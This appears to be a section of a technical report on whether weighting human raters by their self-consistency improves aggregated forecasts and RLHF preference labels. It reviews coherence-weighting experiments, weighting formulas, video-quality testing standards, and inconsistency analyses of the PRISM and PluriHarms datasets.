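Better evidence comes from studies that gave coherent people more influence over a group's answer and checked whether the answer improved. Most of these studies measure incoherence with the coherent approximation principle, which replaces a person's probability judgments with the nearest coherent ones. The farther the judgments have to move, the more incoherent the person is. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a judge called Chris, who gives one event a 95% chance, a second event no chance, and both together a 60% chance. These judgments are incoherent because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all.

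A quiz question from a later study shows the arithmetic. A judge puts the chance that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon at 0.7, that Buzz Aldrin was at 0.2, and that it was one or the other at 0.6. Only one man can have been first, so the first two figures should add up to the third, but they exceed it by 0.3. The smallest correction lowers each of the first two by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, giving 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The incoherence, written ι, is the square root of the summed squared changes:

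ι = √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) developed the approach and allowed for experts who skip some questions. According to Collins and colleagues, it showed that weighting by coherence made group forecasts about sport and the economy more accurate. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni et al., 2011) applied weights on a much larger scale, to nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. The weighted method was significantly more accurate than the unweighted version. However, the study measured people's credibility in two ways, by incoherence and by distance from the consensus, so it is not a pure test of self-consistency.

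In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues asked each person for extra, logically related judgments, then used these to correct the person's probabilities and to set the weights. Together, the two steps improved on a simple average by up to 30%, so weighting alone contributed less.

### A reanalysis of six experiments

Collins and colleagues separated correcting judgments from weighting them. Using data from two earlier projects, they first corrected everyone's judgments, then compared weighted averages of the corrected judgments with unweighted ones.

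The first was Karvetski and colleagues' quiz, in which 58 psychology students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics, such as the moon landing. In one experiment, 28 students judged the four statements together. In the other, 30 students judged one statement on each topic before returning to any of them, so related statements were about 60 questions apart.

The second project ran four experiments with 2,858 participants in total. Participants read about a fictional island with two species of turtle that look identical but differ in how often they carry certain genes. They received some of the probabilities and had to work out the others, which they could calculate exactly with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities given new evidence.

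Collins and colleagues compared three ways of turning ι into a weight, each with a setting β that controls how steeply the weight falls:

- The exponential function is e^(−βι).
- The linear function is ((largest ι in the group − ι) / largest ι in the group)^β.
- The rank function is (1 / rank)^β, where the most coherent judge has rank 1.

For a group of three judges, the weights look like this:

| Judge's incoherence (ι) | Exponential, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 10 | Linear, β = 1 | Rank, β = 1 |
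|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The linear function always gives the least coherent judge zero weight, however small that judge's error. With β at 100, all three functions give nearly all the weight to the most coherent judge, or to several judges if they tie.

Collins and colleagues tested groups of different sizes by drawing participants at random, with replacement, until they had a group of 100. They calculated the group's average error after each draw and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

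On the quiz, weighting judges by consistency cut the average error by up to 21.4%. When related statements were far apart, it beat equal weighting in more than 82% of groups of two judges and in every group once there were 11 judges. When related statements came together, it won in more than 59% of groups of two, and in every group only once there were 27 judges. On the turtle task, the largest cut was 38.0%. Most of the benefit came with the first ten or so judges.

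The headline figures overstate the typical gain, because each is the best result among hundreds of combinations of group size and settings. The groups of 100 also came from only about 30 students, so any one student appeared in about 97% of them. The simulations therefore show very precisely what weighting would do with these students, but much less about its effect with others.

The size of the gain also depends on how error is measured. Collins and colleagues used the absolute distance from the truth, which is 0 or 1 for a quiz statement, and this rewards judges for sounding certain. If a judge thinks each of a set of statements is 70% likely, and 70% of them are true, reporting 0.7 gives an average error of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30, a cut of 29% with no extra knowledge. Steep weights tended to select judges who were both coherent and certain, so some of the quiz gain may have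 come from their certainty. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Karvetski and colleagues had already found an improvement on the same quiz using squared error, under which reporting 1 in this example is worse than reporting 0.7 (0.30 against 0.21).

### People who are coherent by accident

Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons why weighting works. On the turtle task, the same reasoning makes answers both coherent and correct, so the two almost inevitably go together. On the quiz, coherence is indirect evidence that someone knows the answer. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give probabilities of 1, 0 and 1, which are coherent even if that person doesn't know the rules of probability. Someone who doesn't know will make a rough guess each time, and those guesses are unlikely to be coherent.

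This explains why spacing out related statements helped. When the statements appear together, a student who knows nothing about the moon landing can still make the numbers add up. With 60 questions in between, the student has probably forgotten their earlier answers, so mostly the people who know the answer stay coherent. An incoherence score is less informative if the task makes coherence easy.

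Some people are coherent by accident. On the turtle task, four participants answered 0.50 to everything, which satisfied the constraints but left them off by about 0.25 on average. Such participants were rare, but steep weights could let one of them heavily influence a group's answer, and larger groups were more likely to include one. If participants were spread evenly over the experiments and versions of the task, there were about 357 in each, and a single such person would appear in 7% of groups of 25 and 24% of groups of 100. With β at 100, the average error rose slightly as some groups grew from 25 to 100, though coherence weighting was still more accurate than equal weighting.

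On the quiz, steeper weights lowered the average error but made weighting slightly less likely to beat a plain average in any given group. When the most coherent judge was certain and wrong, the other judges had too little weight to offset the error. Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential function because it allows milder weights.

Karvetski and colleagues had already encountered judges who answer 0.5 when they don't know. Such a judge is coherent on a statement and its opposite, since the two answers sum to 1, but fails the Armstrong test, where 0.5 plus 0.5 should not equal 0.5. Leaving the opposite statements out of the incoherence score made the weights more accurate, so the choice of related questions can matter as much as the formula for the weights.

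### Does coherence on one question predict accuracy on another?

In all of these main results, a judge's weight on a question came from their coherence on that same question. A developer could rarely do this, because most preference labels have no repeat or related judgment to compare them with. The developer would have to score each rater on a small sample and apply that score to the rater's other labels.

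Collins and colleagues also tested this by weighting each student's answer to a quiz question according to their average incoherence on the other 59. Most of the benefit disappeared, with small gains when related statements were far apart and almost none when they appeared together. This weighting still beat equal weighting more often than not, so it did little harm. The turtle task gave better results, presumably because anyone who can apply Bayes' theorem to one probability can apply it to the next, but weights based on other judgments were still much less effective than weights based on the judgment itself.

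*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), by Fan and colleagues, reports an experiment with similar results. People's coherence was related to their accuracy, but weighting by coherence helped more on the questions used to calculate the weights than on unrelated ones.

This is probably because people know more about some topics than others. Someone can be certain about the moon landing but guess about the periodic table, and their answers will be more coherent on the topic they know better. A rater's consistency on coding questions may therefore be a poor predictor of how accurate their labels are on medical ones. Collins and colleagues suggest that coherence scores might carry over better between closely related topics, but they did not test this.

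### What carries over to preference labels

The quiz result applies best to comparisons in which one answer is demonstrably better, for instance because the other contains a false statement. A rater who knows the subject should spot the error each time, while one who doesn't may be swayed by something different at each showing. In a 2017 conference paper cited by Collins and colleagues, Miller and Steyvers studied a task closer still to rating work. They used people's consistency across repeated answers to make groups more accurate at putting things in order, though those problems also had a correct order.

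Coherence was a useful clue in the quiz because people who know the correct answers are coherent and people who don't usually aren't. This reasoning doesn't apply when raters compare the tone of several answers, because there is no correct ranking for them to know, and many different sets of judgments are equally coherent. For example, four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, and a rater who follows any one of these rankings will make the same choice whenever a pair is repeated and will produce no cycles.

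Raters can probably also be coherent by accident more easily in preference work than in the turtle task, where only four of the 2,858 people answered 0.50 throughout. A preference rater can follow many simple rules, such as picking the longer answer, the one with more headings or the more confidently worded one, and all of them give stable, transitive choices with little effort. Developers can test for these rules by checking how well length alone predicts a rater's choices and by including pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Those pairs need an answer key, however, and avoiding one was a large part of the appeal of consistency weighting.

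If the target is the rater's own settled view, the rater's usual choice is always correct, so c is 1 and accuracy equals p. No experiment on accuracy could show that the settled view is worth training on.

A direct test would give raters repeated pairs along with other pairs whose better answer is known, and see whether the more consistent raters are right more often. Because consistency scores are noisy, such a test needs many raters or many repeats. If raters differ in consistency as little as those in Abercrombie and colleagues' study, the square-root rule implies that the scores can correlate with accuracy at most at about 0.7 with 200 repeats per rater, and 0.3 with 20. If true consistency correlated with accuracy at 0.5, then even with accuracy measured perfectly, detecting the relationship would take about 60 raters with 200 repeats each, or nearly 400 raters with 20 repeats each.

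## Turning consistency scores into weights

The simplest way to use a consistency score is to discard all labels from raters who score below a cut-off and keep the rest. This suits a workforce that splits cleanly into careful raters and people clicking at random, but scores from a few repeats are too noisy for finer distinctions. With 20 repeats and a cut-off of 70%, a rater whose true repeat-agreement rate is 80% has a 9% chance of being excluded, and one whose true rate is 60% has a 25% chance of staying.

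Weights avoid this all-or-nothing decision. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score:

L = −(1 / sum of all weights) × the sum over all labels of w × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here w is the weight of the rater who gave the label. Developers could combine scores from different checks, such as repeats, rewordings and swapped positions, in several ways, including averaging them or taking the lowest. Taking the lowest penalises raters for bad luck. A rater whose true score is 0.80 on each of four 20-item checks would have a lowest score of about 0.71 on average.

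Raw repeat-agreement, a, makes a poor weight because a rater who answers at random scores 0.5, half as much as a perfectly consistent one. Correcting for chance lowers the random rater's score to zero, but the corrected score, 2a − 1, equals (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that a rater makes their usual choice. The squaring leaves very little weight for raters who are only slightly better than chance. Taking the square root reverses this and gives a weight of 2p − 1.

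| p | Repeat-agreement (a) | 2a − 1 | √(2a − 1) | Log-odds of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The choice of column changes who wins a vote. Two raters with a p of 0.6 outvote one with a p of 0.8 when votes are weighted by raw repeat-agreement, but with the chance-corrected score it takes nine raters with a p of 0.6 to tie.

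### Log-odds weights

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 which weights give a group the best chance of choosing correctly between two options. If p is a voter's chance of being right, the weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose one of two answers is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A vote from someone who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds on their answer by 0.8/0.2 = 4, while a vote from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. If the votes are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

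If one 0.8 rater chooses A and three 0.6 raters choose B, the weights are 1.39 for A and 3 × 0.41 ≈ 1.22 for B, so A wins even though three of the four raters chose B. The odds are 4 to 3.375 in A's favor, which gives A only a 54% chance of being correct. A fourth 0.6 rater choosing B would reverse the decision.

In a panel where one rater is right 90% of the time, one 80% and three 60%, a simple majority is right 84.7% of the time and a vote weighted by the log-odds of each rater's accuracy is right 90.6% of the time. Following the most accurate rater alone would give 90%, so nearly all of the gain comes from identifying that rater.

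The rule requires a correct answer, independent errors, and a known p that is the same for every pair. Preference data fit none of these assumptions well. Two raters who both favour longer answers make the same mistakes, so adding their weights counts one piece of evidence twice. Repeats measure consistency rather than accuracy, so a rater who always picks the longer answer would have a p of 1 and so an infinite weight. If the target is each rater's own settled view, p does equal accuracy, but the raters are then reporting on different things, so there is no single answer for them to vote on.

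Log-odds weights also magnify measurement error among the best raters. A rater with a true repeat-agreement of 0.80 should get a weight of about 2.1, but with 20 repeats, the measured weight could easily fall anywhere from 1.1 to 4.6 by chance. Steep weights caused trouble in the forecasting experiments, where one coherent but mistaken judge could sway a group.

### A sensitivity parameter for each rater

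Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which leaves nothing to vote on. Developers can instead add each rater's reliability to the Bradley-Terry model as a sensitivity, β:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(β_k × (r_A − r_B))

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses β in this way to describe a rater's ability. When β is zero, the rater chooses at random, and as β approaches infinity, the rater always picks the higher-scoring answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) restricts the parameter to between 0 and 1 and interprets it as the rater's commitment to the task.

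Sensitivities are closely related to log-odds weights. If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters with sensitivities of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41 choose A 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Sensitivity also acts as a weight during training, because a label comparing two answers with nearly equal scores moves those scores in proportion to the rater's sensitivity.

A related model gives each rater a probability q of reporting the answer that the shared scores favour, and otherwise reverses the label. Guessing on three pairs in ten, as in the earlier example, cuts A's share of the labels from 80% to 71%. If everyone guesses equally often, weights in the loss can't correct this error because every rater gets the same weight. The model can recover the 80% with q set to 0.85 (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.71).

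The problem is that, without repeats, developers usually fit the sensitivities and the shared scores together, so a rater's sensitivity depends on how well their labels match scores that come mostly from other people. Suppose most raters choose the more accurate answer, while one always chooses the shorter answer. If the shorter answer is also more accurate in half of the pairs, this rater agrees with the shared scores half the time. The table shows the best-fitting sensitivities if every pair has a one-point gap and no single rater has much effect on the scores.

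| Rater | Repeat-agreement | Agreement with shared scores | Fitted sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers accuracy, slips on 10% of pairs | 0.82 | 90% | 2.20 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| Always prefers the shorter answer | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |

The model cannot distinguish raters who consistently disagree with the others from raters who answer at random. Joint fitting is therefore a form of consensus weighting, even though its formula contains a parameter that sounds like a personal trait.

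Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, also let the sensitivity become negative. If an expert's labels consistently oppose the shared scores, the reward model learns from the reversed labels. The researchers acknowledge that this judges experts against the reward model's current ranking. All scores start at zero, so at first every expert has equal influence and the larger side sets the direction. Reversing every score and every sensitivity would fit the labels equally well, so the method needs reliable experts to outnumber adversarial ones. When they did, it found the correct direction in about 99% of synthetic tests, and it outperformed three other methods on four simulated control tasks.

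Those tasks have a true reward, so a rater who consistently disagrees with the others is wrong, and reversing their labels recovers useful information. When raters compare chatbot answers, the one who disagrees may, for example, prefer shorter answers, and reversing their labels would record the opposite of what they want.

Sensitivity measures internal consistency only if developers estimate it by comparing a rater's first and second answers to the same question. The brevity rater then scores as highly as anyone. However, developers shouldn't put that high sensitivity back into the shared model, where it would mean that the rater almost never departs from the shared scores. With a sensitivity of 4.6 and a one-point gap between two responses' scores, a dissenting label would move the scores 99 times as much as an agreeing one. With an ordinary loss weight, it would move them 2.7 times as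 much. It is safer to use the consistency score as a loss weight, or to fit separate reward models for people who want different things.

### Shrinking scores when repeats are few

A rater who matches on all of 20 repeats has probably been lucky as well as careful. The usual statistical remedy is shrinkage, which moves each score towards the group's average:

adjusted score = average + s × (rater's score − average)

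s = V / (V + a(1 − a)/n)

V is the variance of the raters' true rates, a is the group's average rate and n is the number of repeats. Developers can estimate V by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the variance expected from chance. Adjusted scores, like unadjusted ones, allow a fair comparison only if raters repeated the same pairs.

The table applies the formula to a rater who gave the same answer on 90% of repeated items, in a group averaging 74.2%, the average in the two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues. Raters' true consistency rates in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 3 points. The rows with a 10-point standard deviation represent a more varied, unscreened group.

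| Standard deviation of true rates | Repeats | s | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 20 | 0.09 | 76% |
| 3 points | 200 | 0.48 | 82% |
| 10 points | 20 | 0.51 | 82% |
| 10 points | 200 | 0.91 | 89% |

Shrinkage also prevents infinite weights. In the screened group, a perfect score on 20 repeats shrinks to 76%. If the raters were choosing between two options, the resulting log-odds weight would be only 7% above an average rater's.

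The formula works best when true rates cluster around an average. If a crowd consists of careful people and a few who answer at random, it makes more sense to calculate the probability that each rater is answering at random. Suppose 5% of raters do so and everyone else has a true rate of 0.80. A rater who matches on 14 of 20 repeats then has a 2% chance of being a random answerer, while one who matches on 11 has a 53% chance. Here, a cut-off approximates the ideal weights quite well.

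### Consistency weights in video testing

Video engineers have weighted people by a measure called consistency for years. Companies test compression by asking viewers to score short clips, usually from 1 to 5, and then averaging the scores. Li and Bampis (2016), in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, proposed a model that estimates the quality of the clips and the habits of the viewers together. A simpler version comes from Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*:

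score = clip's true quality + viewer's bias + v × random noise

A viewer's bias is how generous or harsh they are overall, and v is their inconsistency. A computer starts with each clip's average score as its quality, and takes each viewer's average difference from those scores as their bias. It then subtracts the clip's quality and the viewer's bias from each score, and uses the spread of each viewer's remaining errors as v. It recalculates each clip's quality with weights of 1/v² and repeats the process until the estimates barely change. A viewer with a v of 0.5 therefore has four times the weight of one with a v of 1.

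The 2016 version also estimated how hard each scene was to judge, and the estimate was highest for a scene with a fountain and a toddler. Li and colleagues left scene difficulty out in 2020 to make estimation faster and more stable.

In one Netflix dataset, a software fault had shuffled the scores of four viewers, and the model gave all four a very high inconsistency. An older rule, which rejects viewers with too many outlying scores, rejected only three because it keeps viewers whose outliers are mostly high or mostly low. Across 22 datasets, the model also fitted the scores better than plain averaging or the older procedures, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. When Li and colleagues deliberately shuffled more viewers' scores, the model's quality estimates changed less than those of the other methods. They compared each method with its own results on intact data, so this test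 measured robustness rather than accuracy.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that publishes standards for such tests, has adopted the approach. ITU (2021) included it in recommendation P.913 as a way to improve data from challenging test conditions. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), known as P.910, describes it in a clause and provides reference code. ITU approved a new edition of P.910 in July 2026.

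Despite its name, v measures how far a viewer's scores spread around quality estimates from the whole panel, not the viewer's internal consistency. The bias term accounts for a viewer who is harsh about everything, but not for one who cares more about smooth motion than sharpness. That viewer would have a high v even if they repeated all their scores exactly on a second viewing. *CrowdRMLE* (Fotio Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala, 2026) adds that bias and inconsistency don't capture how people interpret each point on the scale.

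Asking raters to compare two answers largely removes differences between raters in harshness and scale use, because they only have to put the answers in order. For preference labels, mainly the inconsistency term remains, and it has the same flaw as a jointly fitted sensitivity.

### What weighting is worth

Every repeat costs a new label, so weighting has to compete with other uses of the money. A rough upper limit on its value is easy to calculate for close pairs on which p measures accuracy and errors are independent. If d is 2p − 1 for each rater, ideal weights are worth as much as multiplying the number of labels by

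average of d² / (average of d)²

If 10% of raters click at random and the others are equally good, this comes to 0.9/0.81, or 11% more labels. If a third of the raters have a p of 0.9, a third 0.8 and a third 0.6, it comes to 22%. But for raters as similar as those in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, the gain is only about 0.4%, even if the developers know every rater's true rate.

For a rater who gives 2,000 labels, repeating 20 of them takes 1% of the work, which is worthwhile for finding random clickers. Measuring screened raters well enough to rank them would take 200 repeats each, or 10% of their work, and would gain almost nothing.

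### Dropping pairs and offering "unsure"

Developers can remove unstable pairs instead of reducing the weight of unstable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring each item by the share of raters who answer it the same way twice, then reviewing or removing items with low scores. This clearly makes sense for some pairs. In one dataset they examined, a rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Other pairs are unstable because they raise hard questions, and removing those would leave the reward model with little guidance where people are most torn.

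Measuring each pair precisely is also too expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, estimate that measuring the true split on a close pair to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 81 to 97 labels. They instead train a reward model on all the data, remove the pairs whose two responses it scores nearly equally, and train again on the rest.

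GPT-4 judged 512 pairs 12 times each as a check on whether the score gaps were meaningful. Among the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half and agreed with the original human labels 83% of the time. Among the 20% with the narrowest gaps, it was unanimous on fewer than 40% and agreed with the human labels less than half the time.

Lin and colleagues report that reward models trained on the filtered data had higher "calibrated accuracy" and produced language models that GPT-4 judged better. Calibrated accuracy is weak evidence because it is the accuracy implied by a reward model's own score gaps, which tend to widen when the model is trained on pairs with wide gaps. The better language models are stronger evidence that removing close calls can help. However, a narrow gap may reflect what the reward model has failed to learn, even if every rater is sure of their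 choice. In OpenAI's summarisation project, including low-confidence labels improved the reward model.

An "unsure" button can catch some non-attitudes without repeating comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers, and the ITU lists a skip option among the acceptable changes to its video tests. "Unsure" should be separate from "tie" because the reward model can learn from a judgment that two answers are equally good, whereas a rater who chooses "unsure" has made no judgment.

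The button also affects consistency scores. Suppose a rater makes their usual choice 99% of the time on half of the pairs and 60% of the time on the other half. If they have to answer every pair, their repeat-agreement is 0.75. If they skip the hard half, it rises to 0.98, although their judgment is no better. Developers who offer the button should compare raters only on pairs that all of them answered.

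### Asking again or asking someone else

A rater's repeated answers can serve as data as well as a test. Averaging them removes some of the rater's noise but none of their personal leanings. If n raters each judge a pair m times, the variance of the average is

between-rater variance / n + within-rater variance / (n × m)

For a fixed number of judgments, n × m is constant, so only the number of raters matters. Suppose both variances equal 1 and the developers can collect four judgments. One rater judging four times gives a variance of 1.25, two raters judging twice each give 0.75, and four raters judging once each give 0.50. Even if one rater judged the pair endlessly, the variance would fall only to 1, the same as for two raters judging it once each.

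Human preferences can come close to this case. On one contested kidney pair in the study by Boerstler and colleagues, choices split 53 to 47, and the average person made their usual choice 86% of the time. If everyone was equally steady, the within-rater variance was about 0.12 (0.86 × 0.14) and the between-rater variance about 0.13 (0.53 × 0.47 − 0.12). Asking two people once each would therefore be slightly better than asking one person any number of times. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) similarly found that averaging many numerical estimates from one person was hardly ever better than averaging two from different people.

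Pérez, Janowski and colleagues (2021) tested repeats more thoroughly in *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*. Twenty viewers scored the same 110 video clips in ten sessions. A viewer's scores from a single session correlated at about 0.83 with the average scores of a larger panel. Averaging the viewer's first four or five sessions raised the correlation to about 0.90, and including more sessions did not raise it further.

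Adding viewers to a group reduced its combined bias, but adding sessions did not. With four sessions each, the standard deviation of this bias was 0.29 points for single viewers, 0.16 for groups of four and 0.12 for groups of six. For groups of four, the standard deviation was 0.15 after one session and 0.16 after ten.

Having each rater judge the same pair more than once can still be worthwhile when suitable people are scarce. Ratings from four viewers who each did four sessions typically had a correlation of 0.96 with those from the rest of the panel, about as high as between two laboratories running full tests. If adding a rater costs as much as C extra judgments per pair, the best number of judgments from each rater is √(C × within-rater variance / between-rater variance). With equal variances and a C of 9, the best number is three. Most labelling companies already have many raters on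 hand, so C is small and one judgment from each rater is best.

Averaging a person's repeated answers also helps least when that person is most consistent. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) had people estimate how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging across people improved it more. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate, and each person's estimates varied so little that averaging them no longer helped, though averaging across people still did.

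A third choice is to label new pairs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated this decision with datasets of emotion labels, and spreading a fixed budget over more items worked best in all 15 budget settings. The second extra label on an item improved predictions of other people's labels only 32% to 38% as much as the first. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that also supports labeling more items when raters compare two options, given a large budget and particular assumptions.

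A repeat is therefore usually worth less as training data than a new rater's judgment or a label on a new pair. Repeats are mainly useful as a test, since a few can show whether a rater's hundreds of other labels deserve any trust.

### How raters may respond

Consistency scores may become less informative once raters know that their pay or influence depends on them. A rater can raise their score by remembering earlier answers, keeping notes or following a simple rule. Following a rule is the most tempting because it also saves time. A careful rater with a p of 0.8 has a repeat-agreement of 0.68, but could reach 1.00 by always choosing the longer answer.

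The evidence on memory is indirect because it comes from people with no obvious reason to game a score. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a study of face matching, describes an earlier study in which people took the same quiz twice. Averaging each person's two answers helped more when they retook the quiz three weeks later than when they retook it immediately. The researchers who ran the quiz attributed this to people forgetting their first answers.

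In the video experiment by Pérez and colleagues, viewers changed fewer of their scores as the sessions went on. From the third session, every viewer gave at least half of the clips the same score as in the session before. Pérez and colleagues call this learning, but viewers may also have remembered their earlier scores, since sessions were typically two days apart. Scores from later sessions were no closer to the panel's average than scores from earlier ones, so a rising consistency score doesn't necessarily mean better labels.

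Repeating pairs can also make honest raters perform worse. Amidei cites Krippendorff's warning that longer tasks encourage carelessness and distraction, and raters who recognise repeated pairs may conclude that nobody needs their answers.

Hiding the repeats, spacing them out and swapping the answers' positions makes the consistency score harder to game, but doesn't stop a rater who chooses answers by length. Catching that rater takes golden questions, which are pairs with a known better answer. Developers could pay bonuses for correct answers to golden questions and use repeats only to find people who answer almost at random. Everyone else would then have little reason to inflate their consistency score.

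## What weighting and filtering did in RLHF datasets

Neither of the two studies on real RLHF data tested whether weighting or filtering raters by self-consistency improves a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistent raters were with themselves in two public datasets and calculated how the labels would change without the less consistent half of the raters, but did not train a model on the resulting labels. Models trained with RGPO (Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization) mostly improved, but RGPO scores raters by their agreement with one another.

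### Two datasets of scores

The first dataset, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, mostly about values and controversial topics (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Each participant wrote an opening message and saw up to four answers from different models. They scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, and in every later turn the participant scored two answers from that model.

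The second is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (most harmful). Eight others failed attention checks and were left out. The remaining raters gave an average of 92 to a few plainly harmful requests and 7 to a few plainly harmless ones, so as a group they were paying attention.

Neither dataset contains choices between two answers, so both are limited as evidence about preference labels. A participant who scores everything 20 points lower on one day than on another looks inconsistent, but still ranks every pair of answers in the same order.

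### The same answer with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of near-identical prompts handled by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of the 683 pairs were inconsistent.

In 70 of those 136 pairs, the prompt was the same but the answers were different, so a person who scored them differently wasn't contradicting themselves. In 65 pairs the answers were identical, and in 44 of these they also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues examined those 44 pairs by hand. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by 90 at most.

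The largest gap comes from the stock reply to "Hello" mentioned earlier, which one participant scored 10, 50 and 100. Another participant gave scores of 89 and 15 to a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find). A third gave 87 and 54 to a cautious, neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by probable cause:

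| Cause | Cases | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | The Kanye West answer |
| Confusion about the task | 4 | A model that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A model agreeing with a political opinion, scored 63 and 85 |

They put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in the first row, and none of the 18 cases with subjective, value-laden or task-based content. They take this as evidence that the categories are meaningful. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were almost bound to end up in that row. Only four of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, the kind that worries Ghafouri and colleagues most.

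The greeting's change in score is easier to explain if people score each answer relative to the others on the screen. A standard reply may get 100 next to three worse ones and 50 next to a warmer one. Participants also had a reason to exaggerate, because the top-scoring model stayed in the conversation. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers to discourage people from anchoring on earlier scores, but participants could still compare the four answers in front of them. If the scores are relative, a change from 100 to 50 may reflect different alternatives rather than the lack of a preference.

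Some of the 44 cases may not come from separate occasions, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe them that way. From the second turn on, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. One participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to a reply that expressed pleasure at having given useful tips on investing the participant's money. That sentence seems very unlikely to appear word for word in two different conversations, but it could easily appear twice on one screen, where a participant might score identical replies differently because the task seemed to require a choice.

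Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many identical answers received similar scores, so the 44 cases don't give a repeat-agreement rate for PRISM. One can say only that scores for identical answers differed by 15 points or more in at least 11% of pairs (65 out of no more than 612).

### Two inconsistency rates for PRISM

The rate in the first pool is 19.9% (136 of 683 pairs). In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report a rate of 54.9% (24,138 of 43,933 pairs). Both rates use the same similarity cut-off and the same 15-point rule. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain why the second pool is 64 times as large.

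The most likely explanation is that the larger pool matched prompts but not answers. Four answers to an opening message make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations contain at most about 48,000 pairs of answers to the same prompt. Models occasionally failed to respond, so the actual number is somewhat lower, which is close to 43,933. The rate also stays between 54% and 55% as the similarity cut-off for prompts rises from 0.60 to 1.00, a perfect match. If differences between prompts were causing the inconsistency, it should shrink as the prompts become identical.

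On this reading, the 55% mostly counts people who gave different scores to different answers, which was the task. The same problem probably affects the claim that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which Ghafouri and colleagues use to argue that inconsistency is routine among typical raters. The 683 pairs are too few to provide a rate for each of the roughly 1,400 participants in the larger pool. PRISM may well contain a lot of inconsistency, but this figure can't establish how much.

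The corresponding rate for PluriHarms, 35.7%, has a similar flaw. It covers all seven pairs of similar requests described earlier, including the four in which one request was supposed to be worse. The researchers counted 240 pairs of scores as inconsistent, but in 106 of these the rater scored the worse request more than 15 points higher, as they had expected. In a later table, they class those 106 as consistent.

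### Reworded requests

The later table is more useful because it separates the three equivalent pairs from the rest. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. On the other four pairs, 7.9% of raters' scores differed in the wrong direction by more than 15 points. Together, these are 78 strong inconsistencies among 673 observations, or 11.6%.

The rate varied a lot between the equivalent pairs:

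| Topic of the equivalent requests | Average scores | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

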